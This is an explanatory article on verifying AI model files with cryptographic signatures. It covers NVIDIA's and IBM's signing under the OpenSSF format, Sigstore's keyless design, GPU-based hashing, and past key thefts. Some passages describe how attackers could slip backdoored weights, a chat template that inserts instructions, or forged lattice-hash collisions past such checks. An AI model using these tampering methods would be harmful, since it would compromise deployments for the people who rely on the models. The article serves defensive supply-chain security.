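A company that releases models to strangers can't share a secret key with them, so it has to use signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it has published in the NGC Catalog, its online store of AI software, since March 2025. The signatures follow the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

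NVIDIA started signing models before the format was final. Version 1.0 of the signing library came out at the beginning of April 2025, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format as a standard on 25 June. Two of its four authors work at NVIDIA.

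The example in NVIDIA's announcement is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A valid signature on it shows that NVIDIA published the files but not that they match the ones Meta released, so the user has to rely on NVIDIA for that.

### Checking a model from the catalogue

Suppose the hospital engineer gets a model through NIM, NVIDIA's service of packaging a model in a container with the software that runs it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the steps:

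1. She finds out which version of the model her container uses, because one container may offer several.
2. She downloads that version's files into a folder and downloads its signature, a small separate file named result.sigstore.
3. She downloads NVIDIA's certificate, which contains the public key.
4. She runs an open-source tool called model_signing and gives it the folder, the signature and the certificate.

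If anything differs, the tool prints an error and exits with a failure code, which an automatic script can use to reject the model. (The command in NVIDIA's announcement leaves out the word "certificate". The tool then assumes that the publisher signed with an account identity, so anyone who copies that line will not get the check NVIDIA intended.)

Under NVIDIA's instructions, the engineer downloads the certificate from NGC's own server. That certificate is enough to detect an altered copy of a model from somebody else's mirror, but if she also downloads the model from NGC's server, she still needs a copy of the certificate from another source.

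She also needs a genuine copy of the tool, since an altered one could print "Verification succeeded" for any model. NVIDIA recommends checking the tool's installation package against a known digest.

The container compares checksums automatically when it downloads a model, but NVIDIA describes the signature check as a separate step for the user. The commands also check the copy in the engineer's new folder, so she still has to make sure the container loads that copy and not one it downloaded earlier.

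### How the format is built

A model is usually a folder of files. Suppose this one has four:

- **model.safetensors** contains the weights.
- **config.json** describes the shape of the network, such as its number of layers.
- **tokenizer.json** contains the rules for splitting text into the units the model reads.
- **chat_template.jinja** sets out how to turn a conversation into a single text for the model.

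The signing tool first computes a digest of each file. It then builds three layers around the digests, one inside the next:

| Layer | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| In-toto statement | The path and digest of every file, and a label for the kind of claim | Says which files belong to the model |
| DSSE envelope | The statement and the signature over it | Keeps the signature with the exact bytes it covers |
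| Sigstore bundle | The envelope, and the public key or certificates | Gives the verifier everything except the decision about whom to trust |

In-toto is a framework for recording the steps that produced a piece of software. An in-toto statement ties a claim to particular files through their digests. In OMS, the statement serves as the manifest. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's package description, places the file list in the statement's "subject" field. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for programmers, places it in the "predicate" field, which holds the claim itself. Both place the list inside the signed statement, so the discrepancy matters mainly to people who write their own verification software.

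Two programs can write the same list differently, for example by ordering the files differently or adding a space after each comma, and each version would have a different digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore advises putting the manifest into canonical form, meaning one agreed way of writing it, before signing. A tool can then also compute a root hash, a single digest that other documents can use to refer to the whole model.

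Secure Systems Lab's *DSSE* (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) lists avoiding canonicalisation among its features. This is compatible with CoSAI's advice because the two apply at different steps. The signer uses canonical form so that the same folder always produces the same list. The verifier can check the signature without reconstructing that form, because the envelope contains the exact bytes that the signer signed. This is safer than reconstructing it, which would mean running fairly complicated code on a file that might come from an attacker.

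The signature in a DSSE envelope covers the following string, with a space between the parts:

DSSEv1 ‖ length of type ‖ type ‖ length of body ‖ body

The body is the in-toto statement, and the type labels the kind of data in the body. Without the type, an attacker might take something the publisher signed for one purpose and present it to a program that reads the same bytes differently. The lengths fix where the type ends and the body begins, so the attacker can't move that boundary.

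The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material for checking the signature, which for NVIDIA's models is a chain of certificates. The engineer still has to tell the tool which certificate she expects.

The bundle is a detached file that sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged. CoSAI rejected storing the signature inside the model because developers would have to adapt a growing number of file formats. The statement has room for further claims, such as the contents of a model card, but these were still only planned in version 1.1.1.

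### Why one signature covers all the files

A signed manifest identifies one particular set of files, which prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases. If the publisher signed each of the four files separately, an attacker could combine the weights from the current release with the chat template from an older one, and all four signatures would be valid. This would bring back a flaw if the publisher had replaced the old template because it let users imitate the system's own instructions. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) makes the same objection to signing files separately, that users can mix and match signed files.

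The publisher could instead pack everything into one large file and sign that. Red Hat objects that after a small change to the configuration, the publisher would have to hash the weights again and users would have to download the whole package again. With a manifest, the publisher makes a new signature but hashes only the file that changed. Red Hat also objects that checking the single large file requires loading all of it into memory, but this is wrong for ordinary hash functions, which read a file a piece at a time.

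A manifest also lets several processor cores hash different files at the same time. If a hub (a site that stores and distributes models) offers the same weights in several file formats, the manifest lets a user check only the files in the format they need.

### Changing the four files

To verify the files in the engineer's folder, the tool first checks the manifest's signature against the certificate she supplied. If the signature is valid, the tool hashes the files, makes a new manifest from the hashes, and compares it with the signed one.

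| What happens to the folder or the signature file | Signature on the manifest | Comparison with the folder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | Four paths and digests match | Success |
| One byte of the chat template changes | Valid | One digest differs | Failure |
| Somebody deletes config.json | Valid | One listed file is missing | Failure |
| Somebody adds a fifth file | Valid | One file is not on the signed list | Failure |
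| Somebody swaps in the tokeniser from an older signed release | Valid | One digest differs | Failure |
| Somebody changes the template and corrects its digest in the manifest | Invalid | The tool doesn't get this far | Failure |

A change to the chat template deserves as much attention as a change to the weights. An attacker could edit the template to insert an instruction into every conversation, which would change the model's behavior even though its weights were genuine.

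Red Hat ran the deletion test on one of IBM's Granite models. It signed the model, confirmed that verification succeeded, deleted config.json and ran the check again. The tool printed "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". The wording is a little misleading, because the signature on the manifest is still valid but the folder no longer matches the manifest.

According to Sigstore's documentation, any difference between the two manifests counts as a failure, so an added file makes the check fail. IBM likewise tells users to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any files before they run the check. This strictness is useful because programs that load models often look for optional files by name, such as default settings or an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the model). A fifth file can therefore change the model's behaviour even when the other four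 are intact.

### Files that the check leaves out

By default, the tool ignores files belonging to git, the version-control system through which many people download models. Git creates and updates these files on each user's machine, so they would rarely match the publisher's. Signers and verifiers can also name other paths to ignore. IBM's command for checking its Granite models skips the .git folder and a related settings file.

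An attacker can change any file excluded from the signature without detection. An example in Sigstore's documentation skips README.md. On Hugging Face, the largest model hub, that file is the model card, where developers describe a model's intended uses and limitations. If the hospital engineer's publisher signed the model this way, somebody could delete the warning against medical use and verification would still succeed. Even ignoring the .git folder carries some risk, because it can contain scripts that git runs.

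A verification program can also check only the files listed in the signed manifest and ignore anything else in the folder. This is convenient for somebody who keeps notes or test results beside a model. The program would still detect a changed byte, a missing file or a swapped tokeniser among the listed files, but it would not detect the fifth file. The engineer then has to make sure that the loading program opens only the listed files, for example by copying them into an empty folder and loading the model from there.

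She should also decide which paths the verification will ignore before she sees the download. If she copies the verification command from the model's download page, an attacker who controls that page can add another path to ignore.

### The cost of hashing a terabyte

The verifier has to read every byte of a model to check it, so the time grows in proportion to the model's size. Two papers from October 2025 address this cost. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, move the work to the GPU, the processor that runs the model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar approach at Intel Labs. Their figures allow a rough calculation for a model of 1 TB:

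| Speed | Source of the figure | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s | Gan and Ghodsi's slowest CPU result, 8.6 GB in 26 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s | Spoczynski and Melara's estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB | 6 to 12 minutes |
| 32 GB/s | PCIe 5.0, the link between main memory and the GPU | 31 seconds |
| 100 GB/s | Typical main memory | 10 seconds |
| 3 TB/s | Memory of a high-end GPU | 0.3 seconds |

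Only the first figure comes from a measurement of hashing. The last three are limits on how fast data can move, so no hash computation that has to move all the data can be faster. Spoczynski and Melara's estimates also don't quite agree. They write that a CPU may need several minutes to hash a single 100 GB model, but at the speed their larger estimate implies, it would need 36 to 72 seconds.

A single core is slow because SHA-256 has to work through its input in order. The OMS tool can partly solve this by hashing separate files, or separate portions of a large file, at the same time. If a 1 TB model consists of fifty 20 GB files, sixteen cores that each hash 1.4 GB a second would finish in about 45 seconds if the storage could keep up. A single drive that reads 7 GB a second would take almost two and a half minutes to read the data.

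### Hashing on the GPU

Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of blocks at once. It then builds a Merkle tree by joining neighbouring digests in pairs and hashing each pair, round by round, until one digest remains. The largest model in Gan and Ghodsi's tests, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and occupies 8.6 GB. That makes about a million blocks, which Sentry reduces to one digest in about twenty rounds.

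The layers of a model are usually scattered across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi first tried copying them into one continuous block, which took another 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. A second version hashes each layer separately, so a developer who has retrained only some layers can show that the rest are unchanged. A third version uses a lookup table to read the layers in place. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory and was the fastest in most tests.

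This third version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the gain on the same GPU was at most 30-fold, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, it reached 52-fold. The CPU had 64 cores but hashed each model sequentially, so dividing the work among the cores would probably narrow the gap.

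Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together instead of hashing them in pairs. When one block changes, the program can subtract the old digest and add the new one. Each digest depends on the block's position, so swapping two blocks changes the sum.

However, because the digests are added into a sum of only 64 bytes, an attacker can build a tampered model with the same sum. He can put a backdoor into a few blocks, prepare many variants of all the others, for instance by changing the least significant bits of some weights, and search for a combination whose digests add up to the original sum. With a million blocks, the generalised birthday attack would take roughly 2^45 steps, which is feasible and far fewer than finding a second preimage for SHA-256 would take. Publishers who want protection against deliberate tampering should therefore use the Merkle tree.

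The engineer can't use Sentry to check NVIDIA's existing signatures, because they cover digests of files and Sentry computes digests of weights in memory. NVIDIA would have to sign a second set of digests. Sentry's model check also covers only the weights, so in the example folder it would miss a change to the configuration, the tokeniser or the chat template. Those files are small, though, and a CPU can hash them almost instantly.

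Spoczynski and Melara also use a Merkle tree, and their software is meant to run on GPUs from different makers. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the software loads and hashes one portion at a time, freeing the memory after each. They say only that the time for a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, which is much less precise than Gan and Ghodsi's timings.

They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. Moving a gigabyte to the GPU at 32 GB a second takes 31 milliseconds, so the claim could hold only for weights already on the GPU. Transferring a 1 TB model would take half a minute. But anyone about to run the model has to transfer it anyway, so the check itself might add very little delay.

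### When to sign and when to check

A signature can't reveal changes made before the publisher signed. Google recommends signing during training. CoSAI also advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its statement that signing creates a chain of trust "from development to deployment" is too broad. If somebody altered the weights while NVIDIA was preparing them for release, the company would sign the altered weights and every user's check would succeed. CoSAI suggests one signature at the end of training and another at publication.

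OpenSSF lists three occasions for checking a model: when a developer uploads it to a hub, when somebody selects it for an application, and when somebody uses it to make another model. Checking at upload lets the hub reject a damaged or incomplete release before anybody downloads it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that users may then either verify the model themselves or trust the hub to have done so.

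Trusting the hub again exposes users to an attacker who controls the download site. NGC puts a "Signed" badge on a model's page, but the badge shows only that a signature exists, not that the engineer's copy is intact. An attacker who can edit the page can also add a badge to any model. CoSAI takes the stricter view that users should verify the model in any case.

If the engineer checks the files right after downloading them, she will detect an altered mirror or a damaged transfer, but not changes that somebody makes later on the hospital's own storage. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. An insider like that could wait until the download check was over, so CoSAI wants a further check immediately before a program loads the model from disk.

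Even then, a file can change between the check and its use, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the tool finishes at 9:00 and the container loads the model at 9:05, anyone who can write to the folder has five minutes to replace a file. Symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere, make such a change easier to overlook. NVIDIA's command allows them, so the folder may look untouched while somebody changes a linked file. Spoczynski and Melara add that slow checks encourage operators to save and reuse an earlier result, which may no longer be true.

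The sample code in Spoczynski and Melara's paper leaves such a gap. It reads the model file and computes its digest on the GPU, then opens the file again to load the model. If an attacker replaced the file between the two reads, the check would pass and the code would load the attacker's version.

A safer program reads each portion of the file into memory once, checks it, and loads the model from those same bytes. If the loading software can't do this, the engineer can copy the model to storage that ordinary accounts can't write to, then check and load that copy.

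After the CPU has checked the weights, they still have to travel from main memory to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara warn that an attacker with access to that link or to the GPU's memory could alter them after the check. Sentry hashes the weights once they reach the GPU, so it detects changes made on the way but not later changes to the GPU's memory. Spoczynski and Melara hope that future Intel hardware will protect the processor, the GPU and the link between them, and will produce evidence that the check ran correctly. At the hospital, somebody who could rewrite the GPU's memory could probably also replace the program that prints the result.

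## IBM's Granite models and signing with an account identity

To check a model from NVIDIA's catalogue, the hospital engineer needs a copy of NVIDIA's certificate. IBM signs its openly released Granite language models so that the same tool can check them, but for these she needs an email address and the name of a login service instead of a certificate. IBM's instructions specify Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the signing identity and a login service at an ibm.com address as the identity provider. The signature is in a file called model.sig.

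The instructions have a few pitfalls. Git may download small placeholder files instead of the weights, so the engineer has to fetch the large files separately before running the check. The text gives the tool's version as 1.0.1, but the command below it installs 1.1.1. The text also writes the email address in lower case, while the command capitalises it. A tool that treats addresses as case-sensitive would read these as different accounts, so the command's spelling is safer.

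IBM calls signing an "experimental feature" and warns that later versions may break it. It was less cautious in promoting the feature when it released Granite 4.0 in October 2025. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports IBM's claim that these were the first models to be certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and cryptographically signed. The claim can only be true of the combination, because NVIDIA had been signing models since March.

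IBM still published the instructions in late April 2026, and in July its page *Granite trust, safety and security* listed cryptographic signatures among the language models' features. Granite 4.2 came out on 25 August, according to *IBM releases Granite 4.2* (van Weelie, 2026). IBM Research's announcement, *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, does not mention signing. That doesn't show that IBM has stopped signing its models, but anyone who downloads version 4.2 should look for a model.sig file before assuming it is signed.

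### How Sigstore makes a signature

IBM's command relies on Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. OConnell (2021), in *Linux Foundation Announces Free sigstore Signing Service to Confirm Origin and Authenticity*, names Red Hat, Google and Purdue University as the project's leaders. In ordinary signing, a publisher has to guard its private key for years and get the matching public key to every user. Sigstore instead lets the publisher use each private key once and throw it away, and users check the name of the account that signed. People call this keyless signing, although it does involve keys.

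Suppose an IBM employee signs a Granite model at ten in the morning. Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Threat Model* describe the steps:

1. The employee logs in as Granite.Preview@ibm.com. The login service returns a token, a short signed statement that this person controls the account. The exchange follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind many "log in with Google" buttons.
2. The signing tool makes a new key pair in the computer's memory.
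3. The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the email address and the login service. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
4. The tool signs the model's manifest with the private key.
5. The tool sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. A transparency log is a public append-only record in which anyone can prove that an entry is present and detect later changes. Rekor returns a signed timestamp, say 10:01.
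6. The tool discards the private key.

The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes, according to the consultancy Improving. Hashing a large model can take longer than that, so the tool should finish hashing before it requests the certificate.

Nobody outside IBM can confirm that the tool discarded the key. But a thief who found the key at noon would gain little, because Rekor would timestamp his signature long after the certificate expired. Malware on the employee's computer at 10:01 would be more dangerous, because it could have the tool sign a different model while the certificate was still valid.

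### How the engineer checks it

The engineer may download the model two years later. The certificate has long expired, but she only needs to know that it was valid when IBM signed. Her tool first obtains Sigstore's own public keys, which five people at different companies and universities protect. Any change to the top-level keys needs signatures from three of the five. The tool then makes these checks:

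| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fulcio signed the certificate | A home-made certificate with IBM's address on it |
| The certificate names the expected address and login service | A genuine signature from somebody else's account |
| Fulcio's public log contains the certificate | A certificate that Fulcio issued in secret |
| The signature on the manifest fits the certificate's public key | An altered manifest |
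| Rekor's timestamp falls within the certificate's validity | A signature made later with an old key |
| Rekor's log contains the signature | A signature that the attacker hid from the public |
| The files match the manifest | Altered, missing or added files |

To show that Rekor's log contains the signature, the tool uses an inclusion proof. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for blocks of weights. Suppose the log had only eight entries and IBM's was number 5, with digest h₅. The proof would then consist of three digests: h₆ for entry 6, h₇₈ for entries 7 and 8, and h₁₂₃₄ for the first four entries. Apart from a prefix byte that real logs add to each input, the tool calculates:

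h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆)

h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

It compares the result with the root that Rekor has signed. An entry that isn't in the tree can't produce that root without a hash collision. The proof grows by one digest each time the log doubles, so the proof for a log of a billion entries needs only 30 digests, or 960 bytes. As Red Hat explains, the signature file already contains the proof and the timestamp, so the engineer doesn't have to find the entry herself.

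The tree also shows whether Rekor's operator has rewritten old entries. When the log had four entries, its root was h₁₂₃₄. Anyone who kept that root can check that the operator used it to calculate the root for eight entries. If the operator had deleted entry 2, this check would fail. The operator could still show one log to the engineer and another to IBM, so the people who monitor the log have to compare roots with one another.

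The timestamp requires a little more trust in Rekor's operator than the inclusion proof does. Sigstore's *Security model*, last updated in 2022, says the operator could forge times fairly easily over short periods. Forging them over longer periods is harder because Rekor regularly signs the root of the whole tree together with the time, and other people can keep those signed roots as evidence.

### Why the engineer has to name the account and the login service

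Anyone with an account at a login service that Sigstore accepts can get a certificate and produce a valid signature on any file. When Red Hat signed a Granite model for its deletion test, it used a GitHub account rather than IBM's, and the first check against that account succeeded. Red Hat belongs to IBM, but any GitHub user could have done the same, including an attacker signing a backdoored copy. A valid Sigstore signature is therefore little evidence of a model's origin until the engineer compares the signer's identity with the one she expects.

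The engineer needs to check both the email address and the login service. Fulcio relies on a login service to confirm the address it puts in a certificate. If a careless service let users enter any address without confirming it, an attacker could register there as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and obtain a certificate with that address. The engineer would reject that certificate if she also required IBM's login service. If she required only the login service, she would accept a signature from anybody who could log in there.

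CoSAI therefore has users decide whether they trust an identity before they validate its signature. They can reduce that trust later if they learn that the signer made a false claim. As with public keys, the engineer also has to learn the right identity from a source the attacker doesn't control. IBM's arrangement is better than NVIDIA's here because IBM publishes the identity on its own website and the weights on Hugging Face, so an attacker who controls only the model's page can't change the official instructions. He can still post his own instructions on that page, with an address at a similar-looking domain, but an engineer is much more likely to notice that an address doesn't end in ibm.com than to notice a wrong digit in a public key.

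The hospital could write its decision as an identity policy, a rule about which accounts may sign which files. Sigstore's list of questions for such a policy includes which providers to accept, which copy of the Sigstore service to trust and how to handle revocation. The hospital might accept a Granite model only if Granite.Preview@ibm.com signed it through IBM's login service and the public Sigstore service, and the model's digest isn't on the hospital's list of withdrawn models. The rule has to name the model family, because otherwise the hospital could also accept a model labeled as Meta's that IBM's account had signed.

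### Who stands behind the address

By Sigstore's definition, a valid signature shows only that the signer logged in with the named identity at the recorded time. The signer may have been an intruder, or an employee who had no authority to release that model.

Granite.Preview appears to be a role account, which belongs to a job or team rather than a person. IBM doesn't explain in its instructions who can log in to it. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that the file came from IBM, but an outsider can't tell which employee signed it. IBM may be able to find out from its login records, but the outsider would have to take its word for it. Sigstore recommends that every signer protect their account with a second factor, such as a hardware key, but an outsider can't check through OIDC whether IBM has done so.

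Other kinds of identity point to different people:

| Identity in the certificate | What a valid signature points to | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Role account | A team or company | Everyone who can log in to the account, and whoever controls the login service |
| Personal account | One named person | That person, anyone who takes over the account, and whoever controls the login service |
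| Automated build | A procedure in a particular code repository | Anyone who can change or trigger the procedure, and whoever controls the build service |
| Account on a model hub | The account that uploaded the model | The uploader, anyone who takes over the account, and the hub |

A signature from a personal account lets an outsider see who signed the model, which is useful if a researcher releases her own model. It is less useful for a company's model, because the hospital's engineer would need to know that the researcher may release models for IBM, and when she leaves the company. With a role account, IBM can change staff without the hospital having to change its policy.

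With an automated build, no employee logs in. The build service confirms which workflow (a stored series of commands) is running, and Fulcio puts that workflow's identity in the certificate. Sigstore suggests that the training process could sign each model this way. The signature would then also carry information about where the file came from, which an email address can't provide.

A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision library, showed the limits of build identities. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, the project's own release workflow produced the first malicious releases, so they had valid attestations (signed statements about a file's origin). The attacker uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those files had no attestations. The attestations helped investigators separate the two batches,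 but a user who required a valid attestation would still have accepted the first one. The *Security model* of PyPI, the registry that distributed the library, warns that attestations don't replace limits on who can trigger a publishing workflow.

A build's name can also pass to a new owner. Nesbitt reports that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had tied permission to publish to a repository's name rather than its permanent ID number, so someone who acquired an abandoned name might have inherited that permission. Email addresses have the same weakness if their domain lapses, although ibm.com is very unlikely to lapse.

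OpenSSF has prototyped this approach for model hubs with Kaggle, which Google owns. Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. This takes no effort from the uploader, so many more models might carry signatures. However, the same hub stores the model, vouches for the account and checks the signature. An attacker who controlled the hub could therefore sign an altered model in any publisher's name, and the main safeguard would be the record of that signature in the public log.

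### What the log adds, and who has to watch it

If an intruder gets into the Granite.Preview account and signs a backdoored model, the model will pass every check in the engineer's tool, but only if the certificate and signature are in the public logs, where IBM can find them. If IBM instead kept an ordinary private key and somebody copied it, the thief could sign a model, send it to a single hospital, and leave no public trace. Sigstore makes a similar argument about a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name.

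The log doesn't contain the model, so IBM would see only that its account had signed something with an unfamiliar digest. It would have to compare the entries with its own list of releases. Once it found the intrusion, it could use the log to identify everything the intruder had signed, provided it knew which entries were its own.

All this depends on the owners of identities, because Fulcio doesn't monitor its own log and Sigstore leaves them to search for certificates they didn't request. A free program called rekor-monitor can automate the search. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to prepare it for production use, which was still under way in December 2025. According to Sigstore's documentation, the program can search for identities in only one type of Rekor entry, the default for ordinary files. Model signatures use the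 DSSE envelope, which has a separate entry type, so a monitor with this limit would probably miss them. IBM could instead monitor Fulcio's certificate log, which includes every certificate regardless of what the account then signs.

Even a vigilant owner learns of the misuse only after it has happened. If IBM finds the Sunday signature on Monday morning, a hospital that installed the model overnight is already running it. IBM can't delete the entry either. According to the abstract of a talk at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe (2025), a conference on cloud software, Rekor keeps illegitimate entries permanently, and most people would rather recover a compromised identity than abandon it. Changing the password won't invalidate the intruder's signature, because the account did sign at that time. IBM would have to publish the bad digests, or the period during which users shouldn't trust the account,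 and the hospital would have to add this information to its policy.

### Dependence on outside services

A company that keeps one signing key in a safe relies mainly on that safe, while IBM's method relies on the login service, Fulcio, Rekor and the people who hold Sigstore's root keys. An attacker who took over the login service could sign as any account it covers, and one who took over Fulcio could issue a certificate for any account at any provider. The root keyholders could withdraw trust from a compromised Fulcio, but if an attacker gained control of the root keys, Sigstore's administrators could not recover without getting them back. A less serious problem is an outage, during which IBM couldn't sign, but the engineer could still check existing signatures if her tool already had Sigstore's keys.

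*Why you can't use Sigstore without Sigstore*, a post by Sigstore, replies that every component serves a purpose, which is largely right. Without a trustworthy timestamp, the engineer couldn't tell whether IBM signed during the ten minutes the certificate was valid or somebody else signed a year later. Without Fulcio, something else would have to tie the temporary key to the account.

A rival design called OpenPubkey lets users sign without a certificate from Fulcio. The signer puts a digest of the public key into the login request, and the login service includes that digest in the token it signs. The token can then serve as the certificate, so the user has one fewer authority to trust. In its comparison of the two designs, Sigstore notes that this removes Fulcio's identity check but not the need for its log. Sigstore adds that OpenPubkey's certificates last two weeks by default, and that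 its designers left open how to revoke them.

### Public exposure of the signer

Rekor's entries are permanent and include the certificate, so anyone who signs with a personal account publishes their email address and the time of every signature. Someone who works on a controversial model may not want to disclose this. Similarly, if IBM signs a model two weeks before announcing it, anyone watching the log can see that Granite.Preview has signed a file, though not which one. Someone with a leaked copy could probably recompute the manifest and use the log to confirm that the copy is genuine.

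Signing with a role account or a build identity keeps employees' names out of the log, but it also prevents the public from learning who signed.

An organisation can answer both objections by running its own copy of Sigstore. OpenSSF says the signing format that IBM and NVIDIA use allows this, and Red Hat's *Deployment Guide* shows how to connect a private copy to the organisation's own login service. A hospital group could use one to sign the models it adapts for its wards. Staff who check those models can get the private service's keys from their IT department, and no names leave the organisation.

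For a public release, a private copy of Sigstore loses much of what the public service offers. The engineer would need a trustworthy copy of the private service's keys, much as she needed NVIDIA's certificate. If outsiders couldn't read the log, only the company could look for signatures it hadn't disclosed. The company could publish the log for others to monitor, but that would make the signers' identities public again.

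## NVIDIA's stolen certificates and the care of signing keys

IBM's signing tool discards each private key within minutes, so a thief has little to steal. A publisher that signs with a long-lived certificate has to protect the matching private key for years. NVIDIA failed to protect two of its older keys, which it used to sign software, not models.

NVIDIA told SecurityWeek that intruders broke into its systems on 23 February 2022, took employees' credentials and company information, and began leaking them online. The intruders, an extortion group called LAPSUS$, leaked two code-signing certificates, which developers use to show who made a program, and the certificates' private keys. The danger came from the keys. A certificate alone is harmless, because everyone who installs a signed program gets a copy.

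Malwarebytes' *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported that criminals were soon using the stolen keys to sign malware. The signatures were mathematically valid, so a computer that accepted the certificate would show NVIDIA as the developer. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reported samples signed under both certificates, while Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* said all the malware in circulation used the older one. TechTarget called the certificates valid, but NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022) described both as expired.

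### Why expiry did not stop the malware

The older certificate expired in 2014. The newer one was valid from 27 July 2015 to July 2018. The owner may not sign with a certificate after it expires, but earlier signatures normally remain valid. Otherwise users couldn't install a driver (the software that operates a device such as a graphics card) once its maker's certificate had expired. Windows therefore has to check when the maker signed the driver.

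ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that, for certificates issued after 29 July 2015, Windows required a timestamp to accept a signature past the expiry date. It treated older certificates more leniently. In 2016, Microsoft began requiring makers to submit new kernel drivers, which run with full control of the machine, to Microsoft for signing. To keep older devices working, Microsoft (2016) exempted drivers signed under certificates issued before 29 July 2015, a cutoff that NVIDIA's newer certificate met by two days.

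The exemption covered expired certificates that nobody had revoked. Cisco Talos' *old certificate new signature* reports that attackers later used other companies' leaked keys and false signing dates to load thousands of malicious drivers under the same exemption.

Certificate authorities can in principle revoke any certificate, but they often drop expired ones from their revocation lists because they assume nobody will accept them. Windows did accept them, so an expired certificate could be more useful to a thief than a current one, which its issuer would have revoked.

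NVIDIA advised customers to get its software only from legitimate sources and not to trust expired certificates. The first suggestion is sensible, but most users couldn't follow the second because Windows decides for them whether to trust a certificate. Administrators could block the stolen certificates, but Tom's Hardware warned that this might also disable genuine old drivers.

Microsoft withdrew its general trust in such drivers four years later. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) writes that the old programme made driver authors store their own private keys, which led to abuse and theft. Microsoft had closed the programme in 2021 and all its certificates had since expired, but Windows still trusted them in some cases. By default, Microsoft now signs drivers with its own keys after checking the maker's identity and scanning the code. It also keeps a list of reputable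 old drivers that may still run.

Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* states that Windows stopped trusting the old drivers by default with the April 2026 update. However, Waxman explains that each computer first goes through an evaluation period, which lasts at least 100 hours and three restarts on Windows 11. If the computer loads an old driver that the new policy would block, the period starts again. A computer that regularly uses such a driver may therefore never start blocking old drivers.

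### SolarWinds and the code that arrived before the signature

The attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, compromised the company's build process, according to investigators, although CoSAI cites it as an example of leaked signing keys. In December 2020, the security company FireEye reported that updates to SolarWinds' Orion product contained a backdoor and carried SolarWinds' valid signature. In January 2021, CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had hired to investigate, reported that a malicious program on the server that built Orion from source code waited for a build to start, then replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor. The program restored the original file when the build ended, and SolarWinds signed the finished product as part of its normal release.

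The attackers didn't need the signing key, because SolarWinds unknowingly signed their malicious code. The short-lived certificates that CoSAI offers as the alternative to leak-prone keys would not have helped, and neither would storing the key in the most secure hardware available.

SolarWinds could have caught the change by building the product on two independent machines and comparing the results. A model's publisher can rarely repeat training this way, because training is expensive and usually gives slightly different weights each time. The publisher can instead record a digest of the weights when training ends and check the weights against it just before signing. If it converts the weights to another format in between, it can repeat the conversion on a second machine, which takes little compute and should give identical bytes.

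### A signing key from creation to destruction

A publisher has to create its key from numbers that an attacker can't predict. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming error in Debian, a version of Linux, meant that its main cryptographic library could generate only about 32,000 different keys of each common type and size, few enough for an attacker to compute them all. In 2017, researchers found a similar flaw in a widely used family of security chips, which produced RSA keys with a hidden structure that made some of them feasible to break.

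Valuable keys are usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that creates the key, keeps it inside and returns only signatures. An intruder who reaches the HSM can have it sign malware, but only while he has access, and its log may record what he signed. The intruders at NVIDIA copied the keys and posted them, so anyone could keep signing without access to NVIDIA's network. Since June 2023, the industry's rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates have required owners to keep their keys in such hardware.

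An HSM signs whatever an authorised account sends it, so the publisher has to decide who can request signatures. One employee could submit a release, and a second could approve it after computing the digest from a separate copy of the files. If the approver sees only the digest that the first employee's computer displays, malware on that computer can get any file approved.

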